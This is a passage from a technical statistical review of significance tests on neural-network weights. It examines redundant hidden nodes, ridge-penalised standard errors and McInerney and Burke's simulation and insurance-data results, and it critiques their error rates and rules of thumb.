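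Medeiros and Teräsvirta test for one more node without using random draws. They replace the node with a third-order Taylor approximation, which consists of squares, cubes and products of the inputs, and check whether these terms help to explain the residuals. Six continuous inputs give 77 terms, so the test can require a large sample. An analyst starts with a small network and adds nodes until the test no longer rejects. Each test requires fitting only the smaller network, so the analyst never estimates a network with a redundant node as long as the test results are correct.

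Fukumizu studies the likelihood ratio without such precautions. This ratio compares the best-fitting network with the true function, and its logarithm measures how much the network gains by fitting noise. In standard theory, twice this gain has a fixed chi-square distribution in large samples. Fukumizu proves that with even one redundant node, the gain eventually exceeds any fixed bound as the sample size n grows. With two or more, it grows at least in proportion to log n. Growth can be much slower with only one; Hayasaka and colleagues had earlier found a rate of log log n for one step-shaped node when the true function is zero.

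The log n result depends on steep nodes. Two steep nodes with opposite output weights can form a narrow bump over any small interval of the input, and bumps over separate intervals fit almost independent pieces of the noise. The largest of m independent squared standard normal variables is roughly 2 log m. Larger samples allow more intervals, so the best fit to the noise keeps improving.

Fukumizu's proofs concern the likelihood ratio in networks with one input and hyperbolic tangent nodes, so they do not give an error rate for the group test. The growth is also slow, since log n rises only from 6.2 to 8.5 between 500 and 5,000 observations. For practical sample sizes, this matters less than the fact that the chi-square distribution is no longer justified.

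Limiting the size of the weights rules out the steepest nodes. Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, proves that the reduction in squared error then converges to a limiting distribution, even with redundant nodes. This limit is the maximum of a family of squared normal variables, so chi-square cut-offs are still wrong. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, shows that with bounded weights a suitable information criterion selects the right number of hidden nodes as the sample grows.

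A ridge penalty sets a softer limit on the weights. At λ = 0.01, it subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for a weight of 10 and 25 for a weight of 50. A node that fits noise is unlikely to raise the log-likelihood by as much as 25 in a sample of ordinary size.

### Nodes that the data barely separate

A network can satisfy every formal condition and still behave as if it had a redundant node. Suppose two nodes depend on a single standard normal input, with incoming weights of 1 and 1.1. Because these weights differ, all the network's weights can be identified in principle. But the two nodes' outputs typically differ by only 0.015. With 1,000 observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error for how the output weight is divided between them is at least 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 100,000 observations.

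McInerney and Burke's simulations contain a more realistic case. In their largest network, with six hidden nodes and five relevant inputs, nodes 1 and 6 have these true incoming weights:

| | Hidden node 1 | Hidden node 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.77 | −1.82 |
| x_2 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| x_3 | −0.56 | −0.39 |
| x_4 | 2.24 | −1.92 |
| x_5 | −2.52 | −2.78 |
| x_6 | −2.52 | −2.38 |

The two nodes differ mainly in their response to x_4, which pushes them in opposite directions. Because the inputs are independent and standard normal, the weights alone determine the correlation between the nodes' weighted sums, which is 0.50. In a second design, x_3 and x_4 have no effect, and the other weights appear to keep the same values. With fewer relevant inputs, the nodes have fewer ways to differ, so the correlation rises to 0.99 and little but the intercepts distinguishes them. Node 5 also becomes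 nearly parallel to both.

Testing an input can raise the same problem as testing a node. In the same example, if two nodes differed only in their weights on x_4, the hypothesis that x_4 has no effect would make one of them redundant.

When a hidden node is nearly redundant, the Wald test's standard errors become unreliable. An incoming weight affects the prediction only through its node's output weight, γ_k, so its standard error is roughly proportional to 1/|γ_k|. A node that contributes almost nothing fits both noise and signal, so its fitted output weight tends to be too large. If the true output weight is 0.1 and the fitted one is 0.3, the standard errors of the incoming weights are about a third of the correct size. The normal approximation doesn't account for this uncertainty in the standard errors, which depend heavily on the poorly estimated output weight.

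Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, measures near-redundancy as the fewest nodes a network would need if every weight could move by a small amount ε. Calculating this number exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast for large networks, but it is easy for a network with six nodes. A bigger limitation for hypothesis testing is that the measure uses only the weights, while whether data can distinguish two nodes also depends on the noise, the sample size and the spread of the inputs.

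### Rectified linear units

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks that use it have a continuous symmetry even when no node is redundant. Multiplying a node's incoming weights and intercept by any positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the output weight by c cancels the change. With an intercept of 0, an incoming weight of 2 and an output weight of 8 are equivalent to 4 and 4, or 1 and 16. A logistic node lacks this symmetry because scaling its input does not scale its output by a constant factor.

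Each active ReLU node therefore adds at least one flat direction to the likelihood. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) state in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the information matrix of a ReLU network is singular at every nontrivial set of weights, and that classical inference does not apply to such models. Without a penalty, the matrix has no inverse from which to calculate standard errors. A ridge penalty selects the version in which the squared incoming weights sum to the squared output weight (4 with 4 in the example), so the scale of the weights reflects the penalty, not the data.

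The hypothesis ω_j = 0 keeps its meaning under rescaling, since a zero weight stays zero. An analyst could remove the freedom to rescale the weights by fixing every output weight at 1 or −1 and testing the remaining weights. That would not solve the problem of redundant nodes or of the kink that White's theorem rules out.

### Are the tests indeterminate?

Curry and Morgan, in *Model selection in neural networks: some difficulties*, object to significance tests on network weights in general. They found that the weights of the best-fitting network were not unique, whether they trained it by backpropagation or by a direct search that does not use slopes. They argue that functional relationships between the weights are almost inevitable, so significance tests on weights or groups of weights can be indeterminate.

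Finding several equally good sets of weights does not by itself show that the theory fails, because harmless changes such as swapping hidden nodes or flipping signs also produce them. A functional relationship between weights, such as γ_1 + γ_2 = 3, is much more damaging. Sussmann's theorem rules out exact relationships like this in a sigmoid network without redundant nodes, provided that the inputs vary continuously. But approximate relationships are common, and they can make a test unreliable in any sample of realistic size. The objection is therefore strongest against networks that are too large for the problem.

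McInerney and Burke address this by keeping the network small and adding a light ridge penalty. They recommend no more hidden nodes than inputs. This is a rule of thumb, since none of Sussmann's conditions involves the number of inputs, and a complicated curve in one input can need many nodes. The rule also counts all inputs, although only the relevant ones help to distinguish nodes.

The penalty helps by discouraging extreme weights, but it cannot supply missing information. Let h be the curvature of the log-likelihood in some direction, which measures how much the data reveal about it. McInerney and Burke's covariance formula gives a standard error of √h/(h + 2λ) in that direction:

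| Curvature, h | Standard error without a penalty | Standard error with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 |

As the information about a weight shrinks to zero, its reported standard error first rises and then falls to zero. In a linear model this is correct, because the penalty holds the estimate close to zero in every sample. In a network, training on different samples or from different random starts can end at different points along the same flat valley of the loss, and the formula leaves out that variation. An irrelevant input can then have sizeable weights with small standard errors, which produces a false positive.

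McInerney and Burke suggest checking that the information matrix is positive definite, meaning that the curvature is positive in every direction, and simplifying the network if it is not. In their simulations, they count how often the covariance matrix fails this check. Judging from the table, a stricter check would compare the smallest curvature with 2λ. Below that value, the penalty influences the weights in that direction more than the data does, even if the matrix is positive definite.

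## Simulations in which the relevant inputs are known

White's theorem describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't show how well the tests work with a few hundred or a few thousand observations. To measure this by simulation, a researcher chooses a network's weights, setting those on some inputs to zero, generates many datasets from the network, and counts how often each test rejects.

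McInerney and Burke tested both the single-weight test and the group test on data simulated from networks with known relevant inputs. Every network had six inputs, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. In one version, every input except x_1 had an effect (N = 5). In the other, only x_2, x_5 and x_6 had an effect (N = 3). The networks had two, four or six hidden nodes, and the samples had 500, 1,000 or 2,000 observations. McInerney and Burke generated 1,000 datasets for each of the 18 combinations. They fitted a network to each dataset from ten random starts, with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01 and the same number of hidden nodes as the network that generated the data.

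The main results are the type-I error for x_1, which never has an effect, and the power for x_2, the weakest relevant input. The true weights of x_2 are between 0.14 and 0.29 in absolute value, compared with 1.05 to 2.86 for x_5. For the single-weight test, the results are for the weights from x_1 and x_2 to hidden node 1.

### Error rates and power

The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each test rejected at the 5% level. The three figures in each cell are for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations.

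| q | N | Single-weight test, type-I error | Single-weight test, power | Group test, type-I error | Group test, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.8, 6.6, 6.8 | 59.6, 68.7, 81.8 | 5.0, 5.4, 5.3 | 99.9, 100, 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.8, 4.4, 4.1 | 65.0, 74.7, 88.9 | 5.5, 3.9, 4.2 | 100, 100, 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.4, 5.4, 6.1 | 53.5, 76.7, 83.5 | 3.8, 4.8, 5.7 | 76.7, 100, 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.5, 4.6, 6.0 | 61.9, 80.6, 92.5 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.7 | 85.1, 99.6, 100 |
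| 6 | 5 | 5.6, 5.3, 5.4 | 50.2, 76.2, 85.9 | 5.3, 6.4, 3.5 | 99.0, 100, 100 |
| 6 | 3 | 19.4, 14.7, 12.8 | 43.3, 54.7, 74.9 | 48.9, 32.0, 29.9 | 97.9, 99.8, 100 |

A rejection rate estimated from 1,000 datasets is uncertain. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) gives the standard error of a rejection rate r as the square root of r(1 − r) divided by the number of datasets. For a 5% rate and 1,000 datasets, this is 0.7 percentage points, so a test with a true error rate of exactly 5% would usually reject in between 3.6% and 6.4% of the datasets.

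In the first five rows, the group test's error rates run from 3.5% to 6.4%, so the test works about as well as theory predicts. It rejects slightly too seldom in the fourth row, which has four hidden nodes and three relevant inputs. The nine error rates in that row, for three irrelevant inputs at three sample sizes, are all between 3.5% and 4.4% and average 3.9%. This is probably not just chance, but it does little harm. The single-weight test rejects slightly too often, with a few error rates just under 7%.

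The group test also has good power in these rows. With 1,000 observations, it detects x_2 in at least 99.6% of datasets. With 500 observations and four hidden nodes, it misses x_2 in 15% to 23% of them. The rejection rates for the other relevant inputs are 100% in every setting, so the table's evidence on power rests on one weak input. Because x_2 has different weights in each network, the rows do not isolate the effect of q on power.

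The power figures for the single-weight test are hard to believe because they conflict with other results in the same appendix. With two hidden nodes, five relevant inputs and 2,000 observations, the estimates of the weight from x_2 to node 2 averaged −0.27, and their standard deviation and average estimated standard error were both 0.03. The estimates were therefore typically nine standard errors from zero, so the test should have rejected every time, but the reported rejection rate is 83%. At 500 observations, the estimates of the weight from x_2 to node 1 averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which implies rejection in about one dataset in five, but the reported rate is 60%.

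The guide to simulation studies warns that minor coding errors easily produce misleading results, and that researchers often detect them when a result conflicts with theory. Whatever the cause here, the problem seems to affect only the nonzero weights. For the weights that are truly zero, the rejection rates match the confidence intervals, since the test rejects in 6% of datasets where 94% of the intervals include zero. The group test's power figures are also plausible given the standard errors. The type-I error rates for both tests and the power figures for the group test are therefore credible, but the single-weight power figures are unreliable.

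### The design that fails

With six hidden nodes and three relevant inputs, the group test rejects the true hypothesis about x_1 in 48.9% of samples of 500. The rate then falls to 32.0% and 29.9% in larger samples, which might suggest that the problem slowly goes away. The other two irrelevant inputs give a different impression:

| Irrelevant input | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
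| x_1 | 48.9% | 32.0% | 29.9% |
| x_3 | 45.3% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| x_4 | 45.4% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| Average | 46.5% | 33.3% | 33.5% |

Doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 did not help on average. The simulation error for rates of this size is about 1.5 points, so chance could easily explain the small drop for x_1.

The 97.9% power for x_2 is not comparable with the power of a test that has a 5% error rate. A test that rejected at random half the time would have 50% power, but also a 50% error rate. The test here does react to the data, since it rejects for x_2 twice as often as for x_1. A fair comparison would raise the cut-off until the test rejected for only 5% of the irrelevant inputs, and then count how often it rejected for x_2.

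With 500 observations and six hidden nodes, the tests average 2.98 correct rejections and 1.40 false ones per dataset, so about 32% of the inputs an analyst would report as significant have no effect. With four hidden nodes, the share is 4%.

#### Standard errors that are too small

The immediate cause is that the estimated standard errors are far too small. In samples of 500, the estimates of the weight from x_1 to node 1 had a standard deviation of 1.42, but their average estimated standard error was 0.40, which is too small by a factor of 3.6. In samples of 2,000, the two figures fell to 0.96 and 0.24, making the standard error too small by a factor of 4.

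Such a gap makes confidence intervals too narrow and causes tests to reject the null hypothesis too often. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* lists it among the standard reasons that intervals contain the true value too rarely, along with biased estimates, estimates that do not follow a normal distribution, and standard errors that vary too much between samples.

The estimates are not normally distributed here either. If they were, with a standard deviation of 1.42 and a standard error of 0.40 in every sample, the single-weight test would reject in 58% of datasets, but it rejected in 19%. This suggests that the weights are reasonable in most fits but very wrong in a minority, and that the standard errors do not reflect these large errors.

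Mislabelled hidden nodes would not explain the spread in the weights for x_1. Matching the nodes may go wrong when a fitted network looks nothing like the true one, but the true weight of x_1 is zero into all six nodes, and mixing them up can't turn a zero into a large weight. The group test does not depend on the labels, and it fails more often than the single-weight test. It examines all six weights, so one extreme estimate can be enough for a rejection.

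The degrees of freedom do not explain the errors either. To produce a 49% error rate, the penalty-adjusted number that McInerney and Burke describe would have to fall from six to less than two. McInerney's published software does not make this adjustment. Its file *R/hypothesis-tests.R* compares the group statistic with a chi-square distribution that has exactly q degrees of freedom. The file also computes a version of the p-value from an F distribution, a standard correction for small samples, but for six hidden nodes and 500 observations this raises the 5% cut-off only from 12.6 to about 12.7. The single-weight test, which always uses one degree of freedom, also fails in the same design.

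#### Two nodes doing one job

The estimated output weights point to a deeper cause:

| Output weight | True value | Average estimate, n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1, γ_1 | 1.37 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 2.04 |
| Node 2, γ_2 | 2.73 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Node 6, γ_6 | 2.98 | 4.19 | 4.29 | 4.19 |

Nodes 1 and 6 of the true network are nearly identical when x_3 and x_4 have no effect. Their true output weights add up to 4.35, which is close to the average estimate for node 6 alone, so one fitted node usually seems to replace both. The weights from x_2 are consistent with this explanation. Their true values are −0.14 into node 1 and 0.20 into node 6. A single node that replaced both would need a value in between, and averaging the two in proportion to the nodes' output weights gives 0.09. The estimates for node 6 averaged between 0.11 and 0.14.

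That leaves a fitted node redundant, so the data do not constrain its weight from x_1 to be near zero. Fitted node 1 often does not resemble the true node 1. Its weight from x_5 should be −2.52, but the estimates averaged −0.27 with 500 observations and −0.07 with 2,000.

The estimates for node 2 move away from the true values as the sample grows, although more data should bring them closer. The true output weight is 2.73, but the average estimate falls from 1.29 to 0.22. Ten random starts may be too few, so that the optimiser keeps stopping at the wrong peak of the likelihood. Alternatively, other solutions may fit so nearly as well as the true one that 2,000 observations cannot separate them. McInerney and Burke did not vary the number of starts, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct. In either case, the analyst's standard errors describe the uncertainty around one peak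 and do not account for the others.

Standard errors were somewhat unreliable even in a network with six hidden nodes and five relevant inputs. In samples of 500, the estimates of the weight from x_5 to node 2 had a standard deviation of 0.39, but their average estimated standard error was 0.22. For most of the nonzero weights, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 90% to 93% of datasets. With 2,000 observations, the standard errors were accurate and coverage was close to 95%. The tests on x_1 had the correct error rate throughout, so a network can have somewhat unreliable standard errors without producing many false positives.

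### A usable covariance matrix is not enough

The group test needs a positive definite covariance matrix. In a preliminary study with a similar set-up, McInerney and Burke counted how often they obtained one, with and without the ridge penalty:

| q | N | No penalty, n = 500 | No penalty, n = 5,000 | λ = 0.01, n = 500 | λ = 0.01, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
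| 4 | 5 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 98.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 6 | 5 | 82.2% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 37.8% | 34.1% | 97.7% | 98.7% |

The failing design gives a usable matrix in just over a third of datasets without the penalty, and increasing the sample tenfold does not change this. Adding the penalty raises the share to 97.7% at 500 observations. McInerney and Burke therefore recommend always using a small penalty.

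The improvement comes from the penalty sending the optimiser to different weights, away from very steep nodes. Small changes in a steep node's weights hardly affect the predictions, and the curvature is so close to zero that rounding error can determine its sign. Adding 2λ to the curvature does not itself help a fit pass the check. The covariance formula multiplies the information matrix I_o on both sides by the same symmetric matrix, (I_o + 2λI)⁻¹, which cannot change how many directions have positive, zero or negative curvature (Sylvester's law of inertia). The covariance matrix therefore passes only if I_o would pass alone.

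A matrix that passes the check describes only the area immediately around the fitted weights, so it shows that the fit is at a proper peak, but not whether another peak fits equally well or whether the estimates would follow a normal distribution over repeated samples. The check is almost useless as a warning in the failing design, where only 2.3% of the fits fail it at 500 observations. Even if all of those fits had produced false positives, they would account for about 2 of the 49 percentage points.

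The warning would have been much clearer without the penalty. An analyst who refits the failing design at λ = 0 has roughly a 62% chance of getting an unusable matrix, which is a sign that the network is too complicated for the data. The penalty suppresses this sign more than it fixes the underlying problem. It therefore makes sense to fit the network both ways and treat a failure at λ = 0 as a reason to simplify, even if the penalised fit looks fine. This would sometimes be overcautious. For example, the network with six nodes and five relevant inputs fails the unpenalised check in 18% of samples of 500, although its group test is sound.

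### Do the authors' rules predict the failure?

McInerney and Burke attribute the failure to having fewer relevant inputs than hidden nodes. They write that the tests perform well when N is greater than q and that neither test controls its type-I error when N is less than q. Their own table contradicts the second half of this. Three of the six designs have N below q:

| q | N | Group test, type-I error (%) |
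|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3, 6.4, 3.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 48.9, 32.0, 29.9 |

Only one of these designs fails. Elsewhere, the paper describes the results for four hidden nodes and three relevant inputs as slightly poorer but acceptable, on the grounds that the two numbers are similar. Perhaps the real rule is that the number of hidden nodes, q, must not exceed the number of relevant inputs, N, by much. But the failing design has six hidden nodes and three relevant inputs, and one failure isn't enough to tell whether the difference or the ratio matters, if either does.

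Following their practical advice to use no more hidden nodes than inputs would not have prevented the 49% error rate. All six designs satisfy this rule, including the one that failed, which is exactly at the limit with six inputs and six hidden nodes.

The advice uses p, the number of input columns, because the analyst can count them. The number of relevant inputs, N, is unknown until the test finds it. Using p instead of N makes the rule easy to apply but removes its rationale, since adding columns of random numbers to the dataset would permit a larger hidden layer. The analyst also can't estimate N by counting significant inputs. In the failing design, the average count at 500 observations is 4.4 when the true number is 3, and these false positives make the network look more reasonable than it is.

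The data must distinguish the hidden nodes from one another, and counting nodes and inputs may be the wrong way altogether to judge whether they can. In the well-behaved design with four nodes and three relevant inputs, the test works even though the true weighted sums of nodes 3 and 4 have a correlation of −0.97, almost as strong as the 0.99 between nodes 1 and 6 in the failing design. The negative sign does not matter, because flipping one node would make the correlation positive. The designs differ in where these nodes switch. A logistic node switches where its weighted sum is zero, which is where its output passes through the halfway value of 0.5. Measured along their nearly shared direction, nodes 3 and 4 switch about 1.9 standard deviations apart, and nodes 1 and 6 only about 0.3 apart. Two nodes that trace similar steps are easy to distinguish only if the steps are far enough apart.

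By this reasoning, six nodes could work well with three relevant inputs if the steps were well separated, and two nodes could fail with five relevant inputs if the steps nearly coincided. McInerney and Burke used one set of true weights for each design, so they tried neither case. The comparison also involves only a few pairs of nodes, so this explanation is still a guess, though a better-motivated one than theirs. Repeating the failing design with several random sets of weights would be an easy way to check it.

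An analyst could also run a small simulation tailored to the data at hand:

1. Fit the network without the input in question.
2. Generate new outcomes from that fitted network, using the real values of all the inputs and noise of the estimated size.
3. Fit the full network to the new outcomes and apply the group test to the omitted input, which now has no effect by construction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and count the rejections.

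With 200 repetitions, the standard error around a 5% rate is about 1.5 points, which is precise enough to distinguish 5% from 30%. The simulation keeps the correlations among the real inputs and requires no rule about N, but it treats the fitted network as the truth. If the true relationship contains two nearly identical nodes and the fit has merged them, the simulated data will not reproduce the pair, although the fit's leftover node may cause similar problems. The simulation therefore gives a strong warning if the test does badly, but only moderate reassurance if it does well.

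### How power grows with the effect

McInerney and Burke also ran simulations with two and four hidden nodes to see how strong an effect must be before the tests detect it. They gave x_2 the same weight into every hidden node and raised that weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Power rises towards 100% as the weight increases, faster in larger samples and more slowly with four nodes than with two. The group test gains power much faster than the single-weight test, which makes sense because it combines the evidence from all the nodes.

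They chose equal weights so that a positive weight would not cancel a negative one. This works with two hidden nodes, because both output weights are positive (1.37 and 2.73). With four, the appendix lists output weights of 1.37, 2.73, −1.81 and −2.56. If the power simulations kept these values, raising x_2 pushes the prediction up through two nodes and down through the other two. The output weights sum to only −0.27, so the effects partly cancel wherever all four nodes respond. Some of the slower rise with four nodes may therefore reflect a smaller effect of x_2 rather than the network's greater complexity.

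The start of each curve, where x_2 has no effect, gives another estimate of type-I error. McInerney and Burke report that this error is close to 5% except in relatively small samples when there are fewer relevant inputs (N) than hidden nodes (q), and they refer to their main table for comparison. Among the networks in these curves, only the one with four nodes and three relevant inputs meets that condition, and in the main table its group test has an error rate of about 3.5%. The mismatch may arise because setting the weights from x_2 to zero leaves only x_5 and x_6 with any effect, so the start of the curve represents a network with four nodes and two relevant inputs, which is not in the main table. If that network's error rate is too high in small samples, it is a second example of trouble when hidden nodes far outnumber relevant inputs.

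In any test of this kind, the null hypothesis removes an input from the network, so the error rate depends on whether the nodes remain distinct without that input. A test of x_2 can therefore be unreliable even if the nodes are distinct when x_2 is present.

### Conditions the simulations leave out

The most consequential omission is probably that the simulations never fit a network with the wrong number of hidden nodes. Every fitted network had the same number, q, as the true one, which no analyst can guarantee in practice. If the true relationship needs two nodes and the analyst fits six, four of them are exactly redundant. The failing design suggests that redundant nodes could cause errors, since the tests go wrong there even though all six nodes of the true network are formally necessary. But it does not measure the error rate when nodes are redundant.

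Correlation between inputs matters nearly as much, because real inputs are almost never independent. In a linear regression with two inputs, a correlation of 0.9 between them multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 2.3, which reduces power. In a network, correlated inputs also make hidden nodes more alike. For example, if one node responds only to x_1 and another only to x_2, their weighted sums have the same correlation as the inputs. A network that would be safe with independent inputs might therefore behave more like the failing design when the inputs are correlated.

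The simulated inputs are also all continuous. Categorical inputs such as sex, smoking or region take only a few distinct values, so they provide less information about the shape of a hidden node's curve.

The fitted model was otherwise correct by construction, so the results do not show how the tests perform when the network cannot reproduce the true relationship or when the noise does not follow the assumed distribution. Noise whose variance depends on the inputs is a particular concern, because McInerney and Burke's covariance formula does not account for it. A simulation in which the noise increases with the size of a relevant input would show how much this affects tests on a network, and whether White's version of the covariance corrects the problem.

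The main study also omits small samples, reporting error rates only for 500 or more observations. The check on covariance matrices goes down to 100 observations, where the penalised matrix is usable in at least 96% of datasets even with six hidden nodes. But a network of that size has 49 parameters, about one for every two observations, so the large-sample approximation is unlikely to be accurate there.

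Other activation functions and deeper networks also remain untested. McInerney and Burke suggest extending the approach to several hidden layers. The group test could be set up the same way, because each input would still have its own set of weights into the first layer. But each added layer creates new ways for different weights to produce the same predictions, and the test already fails in a simulated network with one hidden layer and 49 parameters.

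## Real data, where the network's size must also be chosen

With real data, an analyst has to choose the number of hidden nodes, usually from the same observations later used to compute the p-values. McInerney and Burke's analysis of the insurance data shows how much can depend on this choice.

The 1,338 records come from Brett Lantz's textbook *Machine Learning with R*, which describes them as hypothetical patients generated to resemble the US population. McInerney and Burke treat them as ordinary observations and do not use the rule that generated the charges, so nothing outside the data confirms which inputs matter.

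### The insurance inputs one by one

McInerney and Burke chose the number of hidden nodes by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and predicts each part from a model fitted to the other four. The two-node network had an error of 4.634, against 6.107 for linear regression (both in thousands of dollars). This difference is about ten times the standard error of either figure, and adding more nodes did not reduce the error further. The network also predicted better than a generalised additive model, which normally gives each input its own smooth curve but leaves out interactions, so part of the network's advantage probably comes from interactions.

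The two models give these results for each input column. The numeric inputs are standardised in the network but not in the regression.

| Input column | Linear coefficient ($1,000s) | Linear p-value | Network weights, nodes 1 and 2 | Network group p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.257 | < 0.001 | 0.65, 0.06 | < 0.001 |
| Male | −0.131 | 0.693 | −0.11, 0.06 | 0.101 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 0.339 | < 0.001 | 0.02, 3.49 | < 0.001 |
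| Dependants | 0.476 | < 0.001 | 0.12, −0.22 | 0.001 |
| Smoker | 23.849 | < 0.001 | 1.78, 14.54 | < 0.001 |
| North-west | −0.353 | 0.459 | −0.08, 0.19 | 0.415 |
| South-east | −1.035 | 0.031 | −0.16, 0.10 | 0.080 |
| South-west | −0.960 | 0.045 | −0.22, 0.13 | 0.016 |

At the 5% level, the models' results differ only on the south-east. This agreement is reassuring, but it means the network's tests added little to the regression's findings. The network's advantage is in describing the shape of the effects.

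Penalised standard errors have an upper limit, so a weight as large as the 14.54 from smoking to node 2 is automatically significant. For curvature h, the standard error √h/(h + 2λ) is largest at h = 2λ, where it equals 1/√(8λ), or 3.54 for λ = 0.01. As long as the information matrix is positive definite, no weight can have a larger standard error, however little information the data contain about it. Any weight above 6.9 is therefore significant at the 5% level, and any weight above 11.6 at the 0.1% level. This does no harm here, because smoking clearly matters in these data, but an irrelevant input with a large weight into a steep, redundant node would also be significant.

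### Region is one input in three columns

The table has no p-value for region as a whole. The joint test of its six weights would need their full covariance matrix, including the covariances between different columns.

The published p-values give only an upper limit of 0.22 on the joint p-value for the six weights, which could be far smaller. W for the six weights can't be smaller than W for any two of them. The south-west's p-value of 0.016 corresponds to a W of about 8.3, which gives a p-value of 0.22 with six degrees of freedom.

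A rough calculation can test the linear model's three region coefficients jointly. If the four regions have similar numbers of people, any two of these coefficients have a correlation of about 0.5, because both are comparisons with the north-east. The joint statistic is then about 6.5 on three degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.09. The regression therefore offers only weak evidence that region matters, even though two of the three coefficients are significant on their own. The network's result for the south-west needs the same caution, because region was tested in three columns, any of which could have been significant by chance.

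### Age disappears at four hidden nodes

McInerney and Burke repeated the tests with three, four and five hidden nodes. BMI, dependants and smoking were significant every time. Age was significant with two, three and five nodes, but not with four.

The four-node model's non-significant result for age is almost certainly a false negative. In the linear regression, age's coefficient is more than 20 standard errors from zero, so its Wald statistic is above 400. Going from two hidden nodes to four raises the group test's cut-off only from 5.99 to 9.49, which can't explain the loss of such a strong result. The normal approximation may have failed around that fit, or the covariance matrix may not have been positive definite, which can make W far too small or even negative. McInerney and Burke do not report whether the four-node matrix passed their check.

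They take the result as a warning about model selection. By the single-weight tests, no network in the comparison has more than three significant hidden nodes, so the larger networks probably contain redundant ones, and they add that tests on weights leading into redundant nodes can mislead. That is sensible, but the single-weight tests are themselves unreliable when nodes are redundant, and age is significant in the five-node network, which has even more spare capacity. Their rule of thumb would not have helped, because it allows up to eight hidden nodes with eight input columns.

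An analyst can at least repeat the tests at neighbouring values of q. If the result for an input changes, as it does for age, it reflects the fit more than the input. Agreement across values of q is weaker evidence than agreement across independent samples, because every fit uses the same data.

### Covariate-effect plots

A group p-value gives neither the size nor the direction of an effect, and the weights are hard to read. McInerney and Burke therefore plot how the average prediction changes when an input increases by a chosen amount d. They start from the partial dependence function, which sets input j to the same value x for everyone and averages the predictions:

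M_j(x) = (1/n) Σ_i NN(x_i with input j set to x, θ̂)

The covariate effect is the difference between two such averages:

β̂_j(x, d) = M_j(x + d) − M_j(x)

They suggest setting d to one unit or one standard deviation. In the made-up network with age and smoking, increasing age from its average by one standard deviation adds 0.174 for smokers and 0.095 for non-smokers. If one person in five smokes, the covariate effect at average age is 0.2(0.174) + 0.8(0.095) = 0.111. A plot shows this effect for every starting age.

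For a linear effect, the plot is a horizontal line at the regression coefficient times d. McInerney and Burke say that the effect is linear if the plot does not differ from a straight line, but the line must also be horizontal. If the outcome is x², the covariate effect is 2dx + d², a sloped straight line in x, even though the relationship is a parabola.

In the insurance network, the effect of dependants is roughly constant and close to the linear estimate. Predicted charges rise with BMI between about 20 and 35 but hardly change outside that range, whereas the linear model uses a single slope for all BMIs. Switching everyone from non-smoker to smoker adds $23,850 to the average prediction, which is almost exactly the regression coefficient. The increase is much larger for people with a high BMI, so smoking and BMI interact. To show interactions, McInerney and Burke fix the other input at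 two values, such as one standard deviation below and above its mean, and draw a plot for each.

The plots are easy to misread because they show changes in charges, not levels. Among smokers, the effect of age is positive but shrinks as age increases, so predicted charges keep rising with age, but more slowly. McInerney and Burke instead take the shrinking effect to suggest that older smokers have lower expenses.

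Averaging can also hide an effect completely. If an input raises the prediction for half the people and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its plot is flat at zero even though the network uses it. The averages also include improbable combinations of inputs. For example, setting everyone's age to 18 creates teenagers with five dependants.

McInerney and Burke add 95% confidence bands using the delta method, which converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the effect by treating the effect as locally linear in the weights. The bands use the same covariance matrix as the Wald test, so they fail when the Wald test fails. One advantage of plots over single weights is that swapping or flipping hidden nodes doesn't change them.

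### Choosing and testing with the same data

A p-value is calculated as if the analyst had fixed the hypothesis and the model before seeing the data. Suppose an analyst has ten independent inputs, none of which matters, keeps the one with the strongest association, and tests it at the 5% level. The test rejects in 40% of samples, because the analyst has in effect run ten tests and reported the most significant. Medeiros and Teräsvirta acknowledge this problem in their own procedure, where each step is conditional on earlier decisions. The standard errors in their final model therefore understate the uncertainty.

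The phantom-node test for nonlinearity has a similar problem. Selecting the phantom-node outputs that best match the outcome distorts the test's error rate, especially when a preliminary significance test does the selecting. Condensing the outputs without looking at the outcome avoids this distortion.

The insurance analysis is a milder case because McInerney and Burke used the data to choose the number of hidden nodes, q, but kept every input, whether or not it looked significant. Choosing q this way could still favour a network that happens to fit the noise, and how much this distorts the group test is unknown.

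Anders and Korn proposed five strategies for building a network, based on hypothesis tests, information criteria and cross-validation, and compared them in a simulation study. They found the results promising and recommended making statistical analysis an integral part of network modelling. However, a strategy that finds good networks does not necessarily make the p-values from the final network valid. If it keeps inputs because they pass a test, testing them again on the same data can only give the same result.

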